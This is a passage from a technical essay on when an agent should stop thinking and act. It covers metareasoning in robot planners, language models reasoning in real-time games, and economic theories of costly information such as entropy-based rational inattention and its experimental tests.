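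$$J(w,m)=\min\Big\{\,C(w,a)+\mathbb{E}[J(w',m)],\;\;C(w,\mathrm{NOP})+\mathbb{E}[J(w',m')]\,\Big\}.$$

An action changes the world but not the plan, while NOP may change both. The cost of thinking therefore has an explicit part, *C*(*w*, NOP), and an implicit part, the difference it makes to be at *w*′ instead of *w*. Suppose a pause costs 1 and the wind meanwhile blows the agent back a distance that costs 11 to recover. The step of thinking then costs 12. If the wind blows the agent the same distance towards its goal, the step costs −10, and the agent should choose NOP even if it has nothing left to work out.

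The cost of thinking follows from the description of the drone, the wind and the battery, so the modeller does not choose it separately, and an observer can check it without watching how long the drone deliberates.

### Moving before thinking

Suppose the agent in the running example is in a place where each simulation costs 0.005. It can move to a second place, where each simulation costs 0.001, but the move itself costs 0.01. The agent can choose between A and B from either place, and it learns nothing about B by moving.

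If the agent stays, the best boundary is 2 and thinking brings a net gain of 0.032, as before. If it moves, the price is 0.001, and the gain $d\left(\tfrac{1}{12}-3bp\right)$ is 0.0629 at boundary 4, 0.0642 at boundary 5 and 0.0633 at boundary 6. The best boundary is therefore 5, and the net gain is 0.054 after subtracting the cost of the move.

| Plan | Boundary | Average simulations | Probability of being right about B | Net gain |
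|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at once | none | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Think here | 2 | 3.6 | 0.800 | 0.032 |
| Move, then think | 5 | 14.1 | 0.970 | 0.054 |

The move is worth making at any cost below 0.032, the difference between 0.0642 and 0.0320.

Hay and colleagues' theorem on the myopic rule shows that, when the cost of computation is fixed, an agent should not act yet if the benefit of a single computation exceeds its cost. A simulation at the first location has a net gain of 0.023, yet the agent should move at once, because the same simulation costs 0.005 there and only 0.001 on arrival. The theorem's proof assumes that acting ends deliberation, but this agent can deliberate just as much after it moves.

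An agent should also sometimes delay its choice even when no further simulation is worth its cost at the agent's current location. Suppose the agent has simulated B at the first location until *k* = 2. No further simulation there is worth its cost, so under the old rule the agent should take B. But the lower-cost simulations at the second location would still be worth 0.018, which is more than the 0.01 cost of moving there, so the agent should move and continue simulating. It should not choose at the first location until *k* = 3, when the lower-cost simulations are worth only 0.006. An agent already at the second location with the same evidence should keep simulating.

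A rule that considers only the next computation does not account for the benefit of moving. Moving and then running one simulation yields 0.028 − 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.017, less than the 0.023 from running it on the spot. Moving is worthwhile only because the agent will run many simulations in the second place.

### Looking one planning step ahead

Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best combination of planning and acting takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion, but they call the optimal solution impractical. Finding it uses time the agent could have spent planning, which brings back the regress of thinking about how long to think. The agent may also have to run the planner until it halts to set up the problem, by which point it would have solved the original problem and have no computation left to save. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance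 how each planning step will change the plan.

They therefore fall back on the myopic rule, which values each planning step as if the agent would never plan again. To estimate how much a step will improve the plan, they use a planner that keeps an upper limit on the cost of each action and lowers the limits as it works. Suppose the limit for going left is 20 and fell by 2 in the last planning step, while the limit for going right is 21 and fell by 6. The better of their two methods of estimation assumes that both limits will next fall by the same random fraction of their last fall. If this fraction is more than 1/4, the limit for going right will drop below the limit for going left. If the agent stays where it is while planning, another step is worth 1.125 on average, so it should plan if NOP costs less than that.

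The experiments tested the method on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with strong winds. In the simplest version, the agent stays put while it plans. Over a range of costs for planning and acting, the method did better than both planning for a set time at the start and planning at random moments, even when the best setting for each of these alternatives was chosen afterwards.

In a second version, planning and acting each cost 100 in the starting cell and about 10 elsewhere. After one compulsory planning step, the agent correctly left the starting cell and planned later. It needed no foresight to do this, because another planning step was not worth 100. The running example is harder for such an agent. Thinking at the first location is worth its cost, even though it would cost less elsewhere, so a one-step rule keeps the agent where it is.

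In the remaining two versions, the wind carries the agent along while it plans. When nearly all the winds blew away from the goal, the best approach was to plan for one to three steps at the start and then move. Lin and colleagues' agent did well in many runs, but in others the wind took it to a cell that its planner had never examined. It had no record there for estimating the value of planning, so it had to plan, and the wind carried it further away. It did much better after they added a favourable wind along the top row, which gave it a way back. They also tried looking several planning steps ahead, but prediction errors accumulated and performance got worse.

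### A robot that pauses where radiation is low

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, report a known result that looking one planning step ahead is enough to decide when to stop if each step brings less benefit than the last and the cost of a step never falls. Real planners often violate the first requirement. In one of the paper's test problems, an agent searches for sunken treasure, and its plan improves suddenly when the planner finds a route to a better treasure. The planner almost always needed more than one step to find any route, so a one-step rule would have stopped it before it made progress. The second requirement fails when the agent can move to a place where planning costs less.

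Their alternative is to train a controller by trial and error on many problems, so that it learns when planning tends to be worthwhile. In the 2024 version, the cost of planning was fixed within each problem, and the agent planned only before it set out. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) extends the controller to an agent that can stop and plan anywhere along its route. Its leading example is a robot that crosses a radioactive site. The robot absorbs radiation while planning as well as while driving, so it should plan in safe spots and cross dangerous ones without stopping. Some underwater vehicles are even more restricted: they can plan only at the surface, because they send their planning to a remote server by satellite.

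The model uses the same pairs of world state and planner state as Lin and colleagues, and the same choice between planning and acting. When the controller runs the planner, it also chooses a setting that trades plan quality against planning speed.

There are far too many pairs to consider one by one, so the controller's input is the world state, a short description of the problem and a few summary features of the planner. One feature is the planner's estimate of the total cost to the goal if the agent performs NOP now. This estimate accounts for both the cost of the pause and where it will leave the agent. A neural network learns from 10,000 randomly generated problems which option leads to the lowest total cost. Budd and colleagues tested five such networks on 1,000 new problems.

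They compared the new controller with their own 2024 controller, Lin and colleagues' one-step method, and a controller that keeps a fixed ratio of planning to acting. They divided each agent's cost by the cost of the best possible route, so a score of 1 would mean perfect driving with no planning cost. The table gives each controller's average excess over 1, divided by the new controller's excess.

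| Controller | Racetrack with an obstacle | Radioactive site |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, plans anywhere (2026) | 1 | 1 |
| Learned, plans only at the start (2024) | 1.30 | 2.9 |
| One step ahead, plans anywhere (Lin and colleagues) | 1.37 | 2.4 |

On the racetrack, a car can head for either of two finish lines. The nearer one may be blocked, which can be discovered only on arrival. It is sensible to make a simple plan for reaching the possible obstacle and work out the longer route only if needed. The new controller and the one-step method both planned for significantly longer when there was an obstacle. The best fixed ratio had an excess of 1.51.

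On the radioactive site, the robot's actions also fail more often where radiation is high, up to three times in four. In one run, the robot planned for four steps at the start, then drove to a cell with little radiation and planned for longer there. It planned only once more on the 80-step route. The one-step method accounts for the high cost of planning in the robot's present cell, but it cannot account for a better cell ahead.

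Budd and colleagues also removed the controller's ability to change the planner's settings. Its excess cost rose by 18% on the racetrack but almost didn't change on the radioactive site, so most of its advantage on the radioactive site came from looking further ahead. The 2024 controller also looks ahead, but it has to do all its planning at the start. On the radioactive site it did significantly worse than the one-step method, which can plan anywhere.

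In another test, they replaced the estimated total cost of NOP with its immediate cost. Excess cost rose by 10% on the racetrack, where a moving car may keep rolling while it plans, but did not change significantly on the radioactive site, where the robot stands still. The implicit part of the cost therefore mattered only where the agent's position could change during planning.

Budd and colleagues designed both problems to show the benefits of planning along the way, so the figures show what the method can gain in favourable conditions. They also acknowledge that their controller can only choose between planning and following the current plan. It cannot send the robot to a good place to think if that place lies off the route. In the running example, the robot would move first only if the planner recommended the move for some other reason. Lin and colleagues' agent has the same limitation.

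### Slowing down to gain time

An agent that plans while it moves does not need to stop, but it can still run short of time before an important decision. Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2017), in *Planning Time to Think*, compare such an agent to a driver who slows down on the highway to study a map before a crucial exit. Standard route planners never slow down to think, because when two actions lead to the same place, they keep the faster one and discard the other.

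Slo'RTS, the planner that Cserna and colleagues propose, gives a slower action credit for the extra planning it allows. For each route onward from the next junction, the planner predicts how much its estimate of the route's cost might change before the agent reaches the junction. It represents this prediction as a bell curve around the current estimate, and the curve is wider if the action takes longer. It then values the junction at the expected cost of whichever route will look better on arrival.

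Suppose two routes onward both look 100 units long, and the predictions for them are independent normal distributions, each with standard deviation σ. The better route will then look 100 − σ/√π units long on average. A fast action takes 1 unit of time and gives a σ of 8, for a total of 96.5. A slow action takes 2 units and gives a σ of 11.3, for a total of 95.6, so the agent should choose the slow action. If the estimates are already reliable, with a σ of 2 after the fast action and 2.8 after the slow one, the totals are 99.9 and 100.4, so the agent should choose the fast action.

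Here the only penalty for extra computation is that the agent arrives later, and the computation is worthwhile only if it could change a later decision. In grid problems with a series of exits from which the agent could not turn back, Slo'RTS slowed down before the exits and reached the goal sooner than a standard planner. The evidence is limited to simple grids, and Slo'RTS considers only the next decision. But unlike the controllers of Lin and Budd and their colleagues, it can choose an action because of the thinking that the action makes possible.

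### Language models in a world that keeps moving

Language models usually work on tasks that don't change while they reason, such as writing a program. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) measured how models perform when the task keeps changing. They built 100 small video games, including one in which the player types a code on a rotating keyboard, and ran each game at normal speed, slowed down, or paused while the model reasoned. The best model they tested was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which they ran at low and very high reasoning effort.

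| Speed of the game | Games solved, low effort | Games solved, very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused during reasoning | 58% | 75% |

The games and the model are the same in every row. More reasoning raised the success rate by 17 percentage points when the game was paused and by one point when it ran at normal speed. A fixed penalty per word of reasoning, like the one in De Sabbata and colleagues' training method, cannot account for this difference, because the benefit shrinks as a result of changes in the game. Even when the game ran 64 times slower, the model did worse than with the game paused, so some games may stay difficult as long as anything moves.

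One remedy is to think before the game begins. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) paired a model that takes about 19 seconds to respond with one that takes about half a second. The slow model beat the fast one in five of six types of game when the games were paused while the models responded. When the games kept running, the slow model averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and the fast model averaged 13.51. Between games, the slow model studied the fast one's failures, tested corrections in paused copies of the games and wrote instructions for it. With these instructions, the fast model averaged 24.19. As in the move-first example, the agent does better if it does most of its thinking when delay does little harm.

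Another remedy is to let a model learn when to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) train a model on games that advance after a set number of tokens. If the model is still reasoning at that point, the program applies a null action, equivalent to NOP, on its behalf. The researchers show the model each new state of the game as it reasons, and they gradually speed up the game during training.

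One test used an unfamiliar version of Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and come back. At the fastest setting, the world advanced every 50 tokens. A model trained in a world that pauses while it thinks lost every game, always because something happened before it had finished thinking. A model with a fixed limit of 50 tokens per move always acted in time, but it won only 24% of games and lost the rest through fatal mistakes. The model that had learned when to think won 69%, losing 19% through delay and 12% through mistakes. At the slowest setting, 400 tokens, the model with a fixed limit did slightly better, winning 97% against 95%. The experiments cover one small model and two simple games, and the training method requires control over the speed of the world, which is possible only in a simulation.

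### What the generality costs

The number of combined states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of planner states. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a planner that stores one of only ten possible values for each cell has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. In the running example, the modeller only has to solve the problem for two places instead of one, because *k* summarizes everything the agent knows. Few real planners can be summarized this way without losing information.

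The simple limit on the amount of thinking also no longer holds. With a fixed cost of 0.005 per simulation, the agent could run at most 16.7 simulations on average. If a simulation in the second place cost 0.0001, the agent would move there, stop at 9 and run about 27 simulations on average. The limit would then be the value of perfect information divided by the lowest cost in any place the agent could reach, which is 833. If the wind can carry the agent towards its goal while it thinks, the cost may be negative, and then no such limit exists.

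Budd and colleagues reply that the agent does not have to solve the combined problem. The network is trained beforehand and takes very little time to consult, so the regress that worried Lin and colleagues is not a problem in practice. The summary features do not need to be elaborate either. In one of the two problems in the 2024 experiments, the controller did almost as well without any features of the planner.

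They also prove a limit on what the summaries can cost. Suppose that whenever two situations look alike to the controller, the true values of each option differ by at most ε. If no step costs more than $C_{\max}$ and the agent needs at most *H* steps on average, then the best policy based on the summaries is worse than the best policy overall by at most

$$2\,\varepsilon\,C_{\max}H^2.$$

The theorem gives a weak guarantee. If the highest cost per step is 1 and there are 100 steps, the limit is 20,000ε, but no policy can cost more than 100 on average. The theorem is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.005. Budd and colleagues say that ε is hard to estimate, so the case for the summaries depends on the test results.

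Those results hold when new problems are of the same kind as the training problems and the planner has an accurate model of its surroundings. A robot on an unfamiliar site may meet neither condition. Lin and colleagues' method needs no training, so a designer with no suitable training problems may have to use it and accept its shorter planning horizon, but it also relies on an accurate model. If planning costs about the same everywhere the robot can go, and the robot stays put while it plans, the designer can return to a fixed cost and its guarantees.

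## Whether a cost may depend on what the agent believes

Economists disagree about whether the cost of information should depend on the agent's beliefs. Beliefs are harder to observe than a robot's location when it plans or the number of simulations a program has run.

Suppose two agents each run one simulation of B. One thinks B's two possible chances of success are equally likely, while the other already gives odds of about a thousand to one in favour of 2/3. The simulation takes the same amount of computing for both, but it changes the undecided agent's beliefs a good deal and the confident agent's hardly at all. The cost is therefore the same for both agents if it depends only on the experiment, but almost zero for the confident agent if it depends on the change in belief.

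*Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2021) traces the idea that experiments have a cost to Wald's work on statistical decisions, and the idea that changes in belief have a cost to the economist Christopher Sims. In this debate, an experiment is any source of results whose probabilities may depend on the facts, such as reading a contract or running a simulation. In Sims's theory of rational inattention (2003), people decide what to pay attention to by weighing the benefit of better choices against the cost of the information.

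### A price per bit

Rational inattention usually measures uncertainty by entropy. If an agent gives two hypotheses the probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the entropy of its beliefs is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With more hypotheses, the formula has one such term for each. Entropy is measured in bits. With two hypotheses, it is 1 bit at even odds, 0.72 bits at odds of 4 to 1, and zero when the agent is certain. One yes-or-no answer can settle at most 1 bit.

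The mutual information between a computation's result and the unknown fact is the amount by which the agent expects its entropy to fall. If *p*′ is the belief after the computation,

$$I=H(p)-\mathbb{E}[H(p')].$$

If each bit costs λ, the computation costs λ*I*. In the running example, one simulation at even odds moves the odds to 2 to 1 either way. This reduces the agent's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.918 bits, so the simulation carries 0.082 bits. At odds of 4 to 1, the agent has 0.722 bits of uncertainty left. A success, with probability 0.6, would reduce that to 0.503, while a failure would raise it to 0.918. The average is 0.669, so this simulation carries only 0.053 bits.

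At a price of 0.0612 per bit, the first simulation costs 0.005, the same as the fixed price in earlier calculations, but the cost of later simulations diverges from that fixed price.

| *k* | Odds for 2/3 | Bits in the next simulation | Cost at 0.0612 per bit | Cost at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.082 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.073 | 0.0045 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.053 | 0.0032 | 0.0050 |
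| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.033 | 0.0020 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.018 | 0.0011 | 0.0050 |

The cost of each simulation falls as the agent becomes more certain, so the agent should run more simulations. The total cost of a stopping rule is λ times the expected fall in entropy from start to finish. After subtracting this cost, the agent gains 0.0330 at boundary 2, 0.0344 at boundary 3 and 0.0321 at boundary 4. It should stop at 3, after an average of seven simulations, whereas an agent with the fixed cost should stop at 2, after an average of 3.6.

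Bits measure how much an agent learns, whether or not the knowledge is useful. At *k* = 1, the next simulation provides 0.073 bits but cannot by itself change the agent's choice. Tuisov proves that information and myopic value coincide when the agent's task is to state probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. If computation has a cost per bit, every bit brings such an agent the same reward at the same cost, so the agent should learn everything it can or nothing at all.

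### A fixed price in terms of beliefs

With two hypotheses, a fixed price per simulation is also a cost of changing beliefs. Let *p* be the agent's belief that B's chance is 2/3, let *c* be the fixed price, and define

$$F(p)=3c\,(2p-1)\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For any stopping rule with a finite average number of simulations, the expected total cost equals the expected rise in *F*. The logarithm in *F* equals *k*, and *F* is zero at even odds. At boundary 2, *p* is 0.8 and *F* is 3*c* × 0.6 × 2 = 3.6*c*. At boundary 3, *p* is 8/9 and *F* is 3*c* × 7/9 × 3 = 7*c*. These costs match the averages of 3.6 and 7 simulations.

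The match is exact because each simulation raises *F* by *c* on average, wherever the agent starts. At *k* = 2, for example, *F* is 3.6*c*. A success, with probability 0.6, takes it to 7*c*, and a failure, with probability 0.4, takes it to *c*, so the average after one simulation is 4.6*c*. The formula therefore works for uneven boundaries too. An agent that stops at 2 or −4 has a 0.595 probability of reaching 2, where *F* is 3.6*c*, and otherwise reaches −4, where *F* is 10.6*c*. The average is 6.4*c*, which matches the 6.4 simulations the agent runs on average.

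A modeller who knows only how the agent's final beliefs are distributed can therefore calculate its average cost without counting simulations. With either a fixed cost per simulation or a cost per bit, the average cost depends on how beliefs change, but the two differ greatly near certainty. *F* grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Entropy can fall by at most 1 bit from even odds, so at 0.0612 per bit, complete certainty would cost only 0.0612.

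Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs*, prove a general version. Their agent watches a continuous stream of evidence that drifts up at rate 1 under one hypothesis and down at rate 1 under the other, with random noise of size σ. The price of each moment, *c*(*p*), may depend on the agent's current belief. The expected total then equals the expected rise in a function ψ of that belief, where

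$$c(p)=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\psi''(p).$$

The modeller can use the formula to derive a cost of belief changes from a cost per moment, or a cost per moment from any sufficiently smooth cost of belief changes of this form. A constant cost per moment gives the same function as in the running example, up to a constant factor. Morris and Strack interpret this function as the expected log-likelihood ratio, which is the average strength of the evidence in favour of whichever hypothesis is true.

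For entropy, the matching cost per moment is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the agent is undecided. This product is 0.25 at even odds and 0.16 at odds of 4 to 1, so the cost should fall to 64% of its starting value. The discrete simulations in the table show the same fall, from 0.0050 to 0.0032. Morris and Strack think a cost that falls as the agent becomes more confident may describe mental processing well, but find it less natural for gathering physical evidence.

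The two costs can lead to opposite behaviour. Morris and Strack consider an agent who has to divide her consumption between two possible states before she knows which will occur. With a constant price per moment, she pays for information when she is unsure and does without it when she is nearly certain. With an entropy cost in a middle range and a relative risk aversion above 1, meaning that she strongly dislikes uneven consumption, she pays only if she is already fairly sure. (The printed lemma gives this result for risk aversion below 1, but its proof shows that it holds above 1.)

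The equivalence is less complete with more than two hypotheses. With two, the agent can reach any distribution of final beliefs whose average equals its starting belief. With four or more, it can't, because two numbers, the running total of the evidence and the elapsed time, fix the odds between every pair of hypotheses. A cost function may then assign a cost to beliefs that the agent could never reach by observing. Even with two hypotheses, the agent can't become certain, since no finite amount of noisy evidence establishes certainty.

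### Costs that no experiment could have

The cost per moment that corresponds to entropy depends on what the agent believes at that moment. Denti and colleagues find that if the cost may depend only on the experiment, many popular costs of belief changes, including the entropy cost, could not come from any underlying experiments.

To see why, consider an agent that wants to be certain of the truth and so needs a perfectly revealing experiment. If the cost depends only on the experiment, it is the same whatever the agent believed beforehand. If each bit of information has a fixed cost, the total is proportional to the entropy of the agent's prior beliefs, which is 1 bit at even odds, 0.011 bits at about a thousand to one, and arbitrarily close to zero for an agent that is confident enough. A cost that meets both conditions must be zero, because it is the same for every prior and arbitrarily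 small for some. The argument rules out every non-zero cost that equals the expected rise in a bounded function of belief. It doesn't rule out *F*, because *F* is unbounded.

A defender might hope that an agent could get the same pattern by running several experiments in sequence and stopping early when it is lucky. Denti and colleagues show that sequences do let the cost vary with beliefs, though only within limits. Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty. A free test detects half of all faults and never gives a false alarm, and a full inspection costs 1. An agent that has to know the truth runs the free test and pays for the inspection only if the test finds nothing. If it starts with a probability π that the machine is faulty, it expects to pay

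$$1-\frac{\pi}{2},$$

which is 0.75 at π = 0.5 and 0.55 at π = 0.9. As the agent becomes certain of a fault, the expected cost falls toward 0.5 and no further. With two hypotheses, Denti and colleagues prove that no sequence of experiments, however long, produces the entropy cost.

They concede that the difference can be negligible when one agent makes one decision from known prior beliefs. It matters most in games, where each player's beliefs depend on what the others do. In an example by Ravid, a seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in a long, complicated contract. The buyer knows what the good is worth to her but has to read the contract to find the price.

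If reading costs a fixed amount per bit of information, a buyer who is sure of the price can read the entire contract at no cost, because she expects to learn nothing from it. She can plan to check every clause, buy at the price she expects and refuse at any other. The seller's best response is to offer the price she expects. The same reasoning holds for every price up to the good's value, so the theory predicts almost nothing about who gains from the trade. Ravid gets a prediction by keeping only the outcomes that survive small random departures by the seller.

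If the cost attaches to the reading, the buyer can't always buy. If she always bought, reading would be a waste, so she would stop reading, and the seller would raise the price above the good's value. If she ever buys, she must gain something on average, or she would have no reason to read. Denti and colleagues need to assume only that informative reading costs something and uninformative reading costs nothing. Their published 2022 article traces known difficulties with rational inattention in games to this inconsistency.

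### Prices that ignore the prior

Denti and colleagues propose a fix that still uses entropy. The modeller calculates how far an experiment would reduce entropy from a fixed set of reference beliefs, such as even odds, and bases the cost on that reduction, whatever the agent actually believes. In the running example, each simulation then counts as 0.082 bits at every value of *k*, so when the cost is applied to one simulation at a time, it is fixed at 0.005 per simulation.

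Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, start from principles instead of repairing an existing formula. They require equally informative experiments to cost the same. Two independent experiments must together cost the sum of their separate costs, and an experiment that works with probability one half, and otherwise gives no information, must cost half as much as one that always works. With a technical condition that rules out sudden jumps, these requirements leave only one family of costs:

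$$C=\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}\,D(P_i\,\|\,P_j).$$

*P*ᵢ lists the probabilities of the experiment's results if hypothesis *i* is true. *D*(*P*ᵢ‖*P*ⱼ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under *i* than under *j*, when *i* is true. The weight βᵢⱼ is the cost per unit of evidence for *i* against *j*. The formula does not include prior beliefs.

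In the running example, a success is twice as probable if B's chance is 2/3 as it is if the chance is 1/3, and a failure is half as probable. If the chance is 2/3, the base-2 logarithm of this ratio averages 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a bit. If the chance is 1/3, the logarithm of the inverse ratio has the same average. With both weights equal to β, one simulation costs 2β/3 and ten cost ten times as much. Setting β = 0.0075 gives the earlier cost of 0.005 per simulation.

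If an experiment's cost is proportional to the bits of information it provides, a hundred simulations can cost less than twice as much as ten, although they require ten times the work. Starting from even odds, ten simulations provide 0.54 bits and a hundred provide 0.999. Pomatto and colleagues compare this with a company that telephones customers about a new product. If each call takes the same time, a hundred calls should cost ten times as much as ten. They acknowledge that a large set-up cost would break this proportion, and that whether it holds in a given case is an empirical question.

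### Replies on behalf of belief

Several economists have answered the charge of inconsistency by deriving the entropy cost from a sequence of small steps. Morris and Strack use a cost at each moment that depends on the agent's beliefs, and Bloedel and Zhong use discrete steps. Denti and colleagues reply that this is circular, because it explains why the total cost depends on beliefs by assuming that the cost of each step does, and that assumption also needs an explanation.

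A second defence distinguishes producing information from processing it. Pomatto and colleagues compare their cost to what a newspaper spends on finding the news, and Sims's to the effort of reading it. A reader who already knows most of a story may well get through it faster, even though the reporters worked just as hard. Denti and colleagues think their framework also covers reading, by treating each level of attention as an experiment with its own psychological cost.

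Coding theory offers one way a cost could depend on what the agent believes. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, describe the mind as a channel that carries messages about the current situation to the part that selects an action. An efficient code gives short codewords to common messages and long ones to rare messages, as Morse code does with letters. If an agent's code is suited to its beliefs, a message it expects takes few bits, and mutual information gives the smallest average number of bits it has to send.

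This mechanism accounts for sending a message but not for the work of producing it. A program that simulates B executes the same instructions whether the odds are 16 to 1 or even. It might need fewer bits to report the result at 16 to 1, but that saving matters only if transmission is a significant part of the cost. The fixed cost therefore describes such a program better. The defence of entropy as a measure of cost is strongest for perception and memory, where the capacity to carry a message may be the scarce resource.

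### Counting red balls

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four laboratory experiments that tested these ideas. Subjects saw a screen of red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. They knew in advance how likely each number was. They had no time limit and paid nothing to look, so a subject with no internal cost of attention would have counted the balls. The subjects generally did not count them.

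Dean and Neligh gave each subject the same problem many times to estimate how often the subject chose each action for each number of red balls. They used these frequencies to test rational inattention without assuming any particular cost. The test has two conditions. First, each action must be the best one given the situations in which the subject chose it. Second, using the information from one problem in another must not raise the total payoff across problems, before costs.

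The first experiment showed that people's attention depends on the options they have. Adding an action made some subjects more likely to choose one that was already available. This cannot happen in models where people perceive with fixed accuracy or have tastes that vary at random, but it can under rational inattention. A new action can give people a reason to look more carefully, and what they see may favour an old one.

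The second experiment had two possible states and two actions, and varied the reward for a correct answer. Eighty-one percent of subjects showed no significant violation of either condition, so some cost of information can account for their choices. Dean and Neligh call this setting an undemanding test. They also found that costs differed widely between subjects. Most subjects responded less strongly to rewards than they would if information had a constant cost per bit.

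The running example shows how strong that predicted response is. If every payoff is multiplied by *r*, the best final belief at a price of λ per bit satisfies

$$\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{r}{6\lambda},$$

apart from rounding to a whole number of steps. Doubling the payoffs therefore squares the odds that the agent should demand. Under a fixed price, the odds grow much more slowly.

| Payoffs | Best boundary at a fixed price of 0.005 | Best boundary at 0.0612 per bit |
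|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 |
| Doubled | 3 | 5 or 6 (almost equally good) |
| Ten times as large | 6 | 27 |

At a boundary of 6, the agent acts at odds of 64 to 1. At 27, it waits for odds of about 134 million to 1, because becoming slightly more certain costs so little once it is nearly certain. A weaker response than this is evidence against a constant cost per bit, but it does not establish a fixed cost per step, since many other costs would also produce one.

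The third experiment changed the prior probabilities, and subjects took them into account fairly well. An agent with a price per bit should end with the same beliefs after a moderate change in its prior probabilities, but the evidence on this was mixed. This prediction doesn't distinguish a price per bit from a fixed price, because an agent that stops at 2 or −2 does so whether it starts at 0 or at 1.

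The fourth experiment gave the clearest evidence against entropy. Subjects chose between two actions, and each action paid the same amount across many different numbers of red balls. Entropy does not depend on how similar two situations are, so a constant cost per bit predicts the same behaviour in all situations with the same payoffs. But subjects could tell 60 red balls from 50 more easily than 51 from 50.

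The formula of Pomatto and colleagues allows for this. If the states are quantities, and a measurement with a standard amount of noise always costs the same, each weight must be

$$\beta_{ij}=\frac{\kappa}{(i-j)^2}.$$

Evidence that separates 51 balls from 50 then costs a hundred times as much as equally strong evidence that separates 60 from 50. Dean and Neligh found that the models that best fit their data make nearby states harder to distinguish, and either replace Shannon's entropy with a more general measure or make the cost a nonlinear function of mutual information. In the version published in 2023, they again conclude that behaviour responds to incentives as rational inattention predicts, but not as it would if costs were linear in entropy.

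Liu and colleagues reach a related result with a different task. In one of their four experiments, 97 people saw one of four images on each trial and pressed one of four keys. The right key for an image earned a reward three times in four, and the others once in four. The pause between trials was 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds. In another experiment, 99 people worked with sets of two, four or six images. The other two experiments used heavier loads and different rewards.

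Liu and colleagues measured the mutual information between the image shown and the key pressed. It is zero for someone who ignores the images and 2 bits for someone who always presses the right one of four keys. They also modelled the time that careful responses take, to separate mental cost from the opportunity cost of time. The best-fitting cost was proportional to the square of the number of bits, so going from 1 bit to 2 adds three times as much cost as going from 0 to 1. They planned the behavioural tests in advance but added the comparison of cost functions afterwards, so the quadratic form needs a new test.

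Under the squared cost, the cost of the next bit depends on how many bits the agent uses in total, so the agent's current belief no longer determines it. This is a problem for modellers who want to assign a cost to each separate change in belief. With two hypotheses, the fixed cost and the cost per bit both equal the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, derives testable conditions for a cost to have this form. He finds the assumption that it does compelling for some experimental situations but not for others, and proposes a more general cost.

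### A cost that explains everything

If entropy fails and a modeller may use any other function of belief as the cost, no single decision problem can prove the theory wrong. Every stopping rule that is certain to stop eventually is optimal under some such cost.

An odd rule for the running example is to stop when *k* reaches 5 or −1. This rule is optimal if a simulation costs 2 when *k* is at either of those values and nothing when *k* is between them. No payoff exceeds 1, so a simulation at 5 or −1 costs more than it could gain the agent, and the agent should stop there. An agent that stopped earlier could do at least as well by continuing to 5 or −1, because free information never lowers the expected payoff of the final choice.

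The proof works the same way for any other rule. The modeller lists the mental states in which the agent continues and sets the cost of the next computation to zero there, then sets a prohibitively high cost for every computation in the states where the agent stops. If the rule depends on the number of steps as well as on beliefs, so does the cost. In this example, a tiny positive cost would work as well as zero, because further simulations might still change the agent's choice in each of the five states where it continues. This addresses two possible objections to a zero cost, that it leaves the agent indifferent in some states and that every computation must cost something.

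Finding a cost that makes a person's stopping rule optimal is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the person stops optimally. As with a fixed price, the theory can be tested only if the modeller keeps the same cost when something else changes. The cost in the example implies that the agent will still stop at 5 or −1 if every payoff is halved. If the agent then stops somewhere else, the modeller must reject that cost.

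Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test that works even if the modeller knows nothing about the cost except that it stays the same. Suppose a person earns 1 for a correct answer and is right 80% of the time, but is right only 70% of the time when the reward rises to 2. Let *K*₈₀ and *K*₇₀ be the costs of the information behind each level of accuracy. If both choices were optimal, then

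$$0.8-K_{80}\ge 0.7-K_{70}\quad\text{and}\quad 1.4-K_{70}\ge 1.6-K_{80}.$$

Adding the two inequalities removes the costs and leaves 2.2 ≥ 2.3, which is false. So no cost of information could make this person's behaviour optimal, however it depended on beliefs. Dean and Neligh used this comparison between problems, and in their second experiment 19% of subjects significantly violated at least one of the two conditions.

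Passing it still leaves a wide choice of costs. Caplin and Dean show that choices only partly reveal the cost, so a modeller who wants to settle on one needs other evidence. Icard describes claims of rationality as conditional claims that an agent does the best it can given certain goals and limits. If the only evidence for those limits is the behaviour being explained, calling the behaviour rational adds nothing to the observation.

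The modeller can measure a program's cost directly. If a simulation takes as long at *k* = 5 as at *k* = 4, its running time can't explain a cost that jumps from 0 to 2 between them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a measure of a person's mental effort that works across different tasks, so for people the modeller has to rely on comparisons between problems, like those of Caplin and Dean.

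## What observed stopping times reveal about the cost

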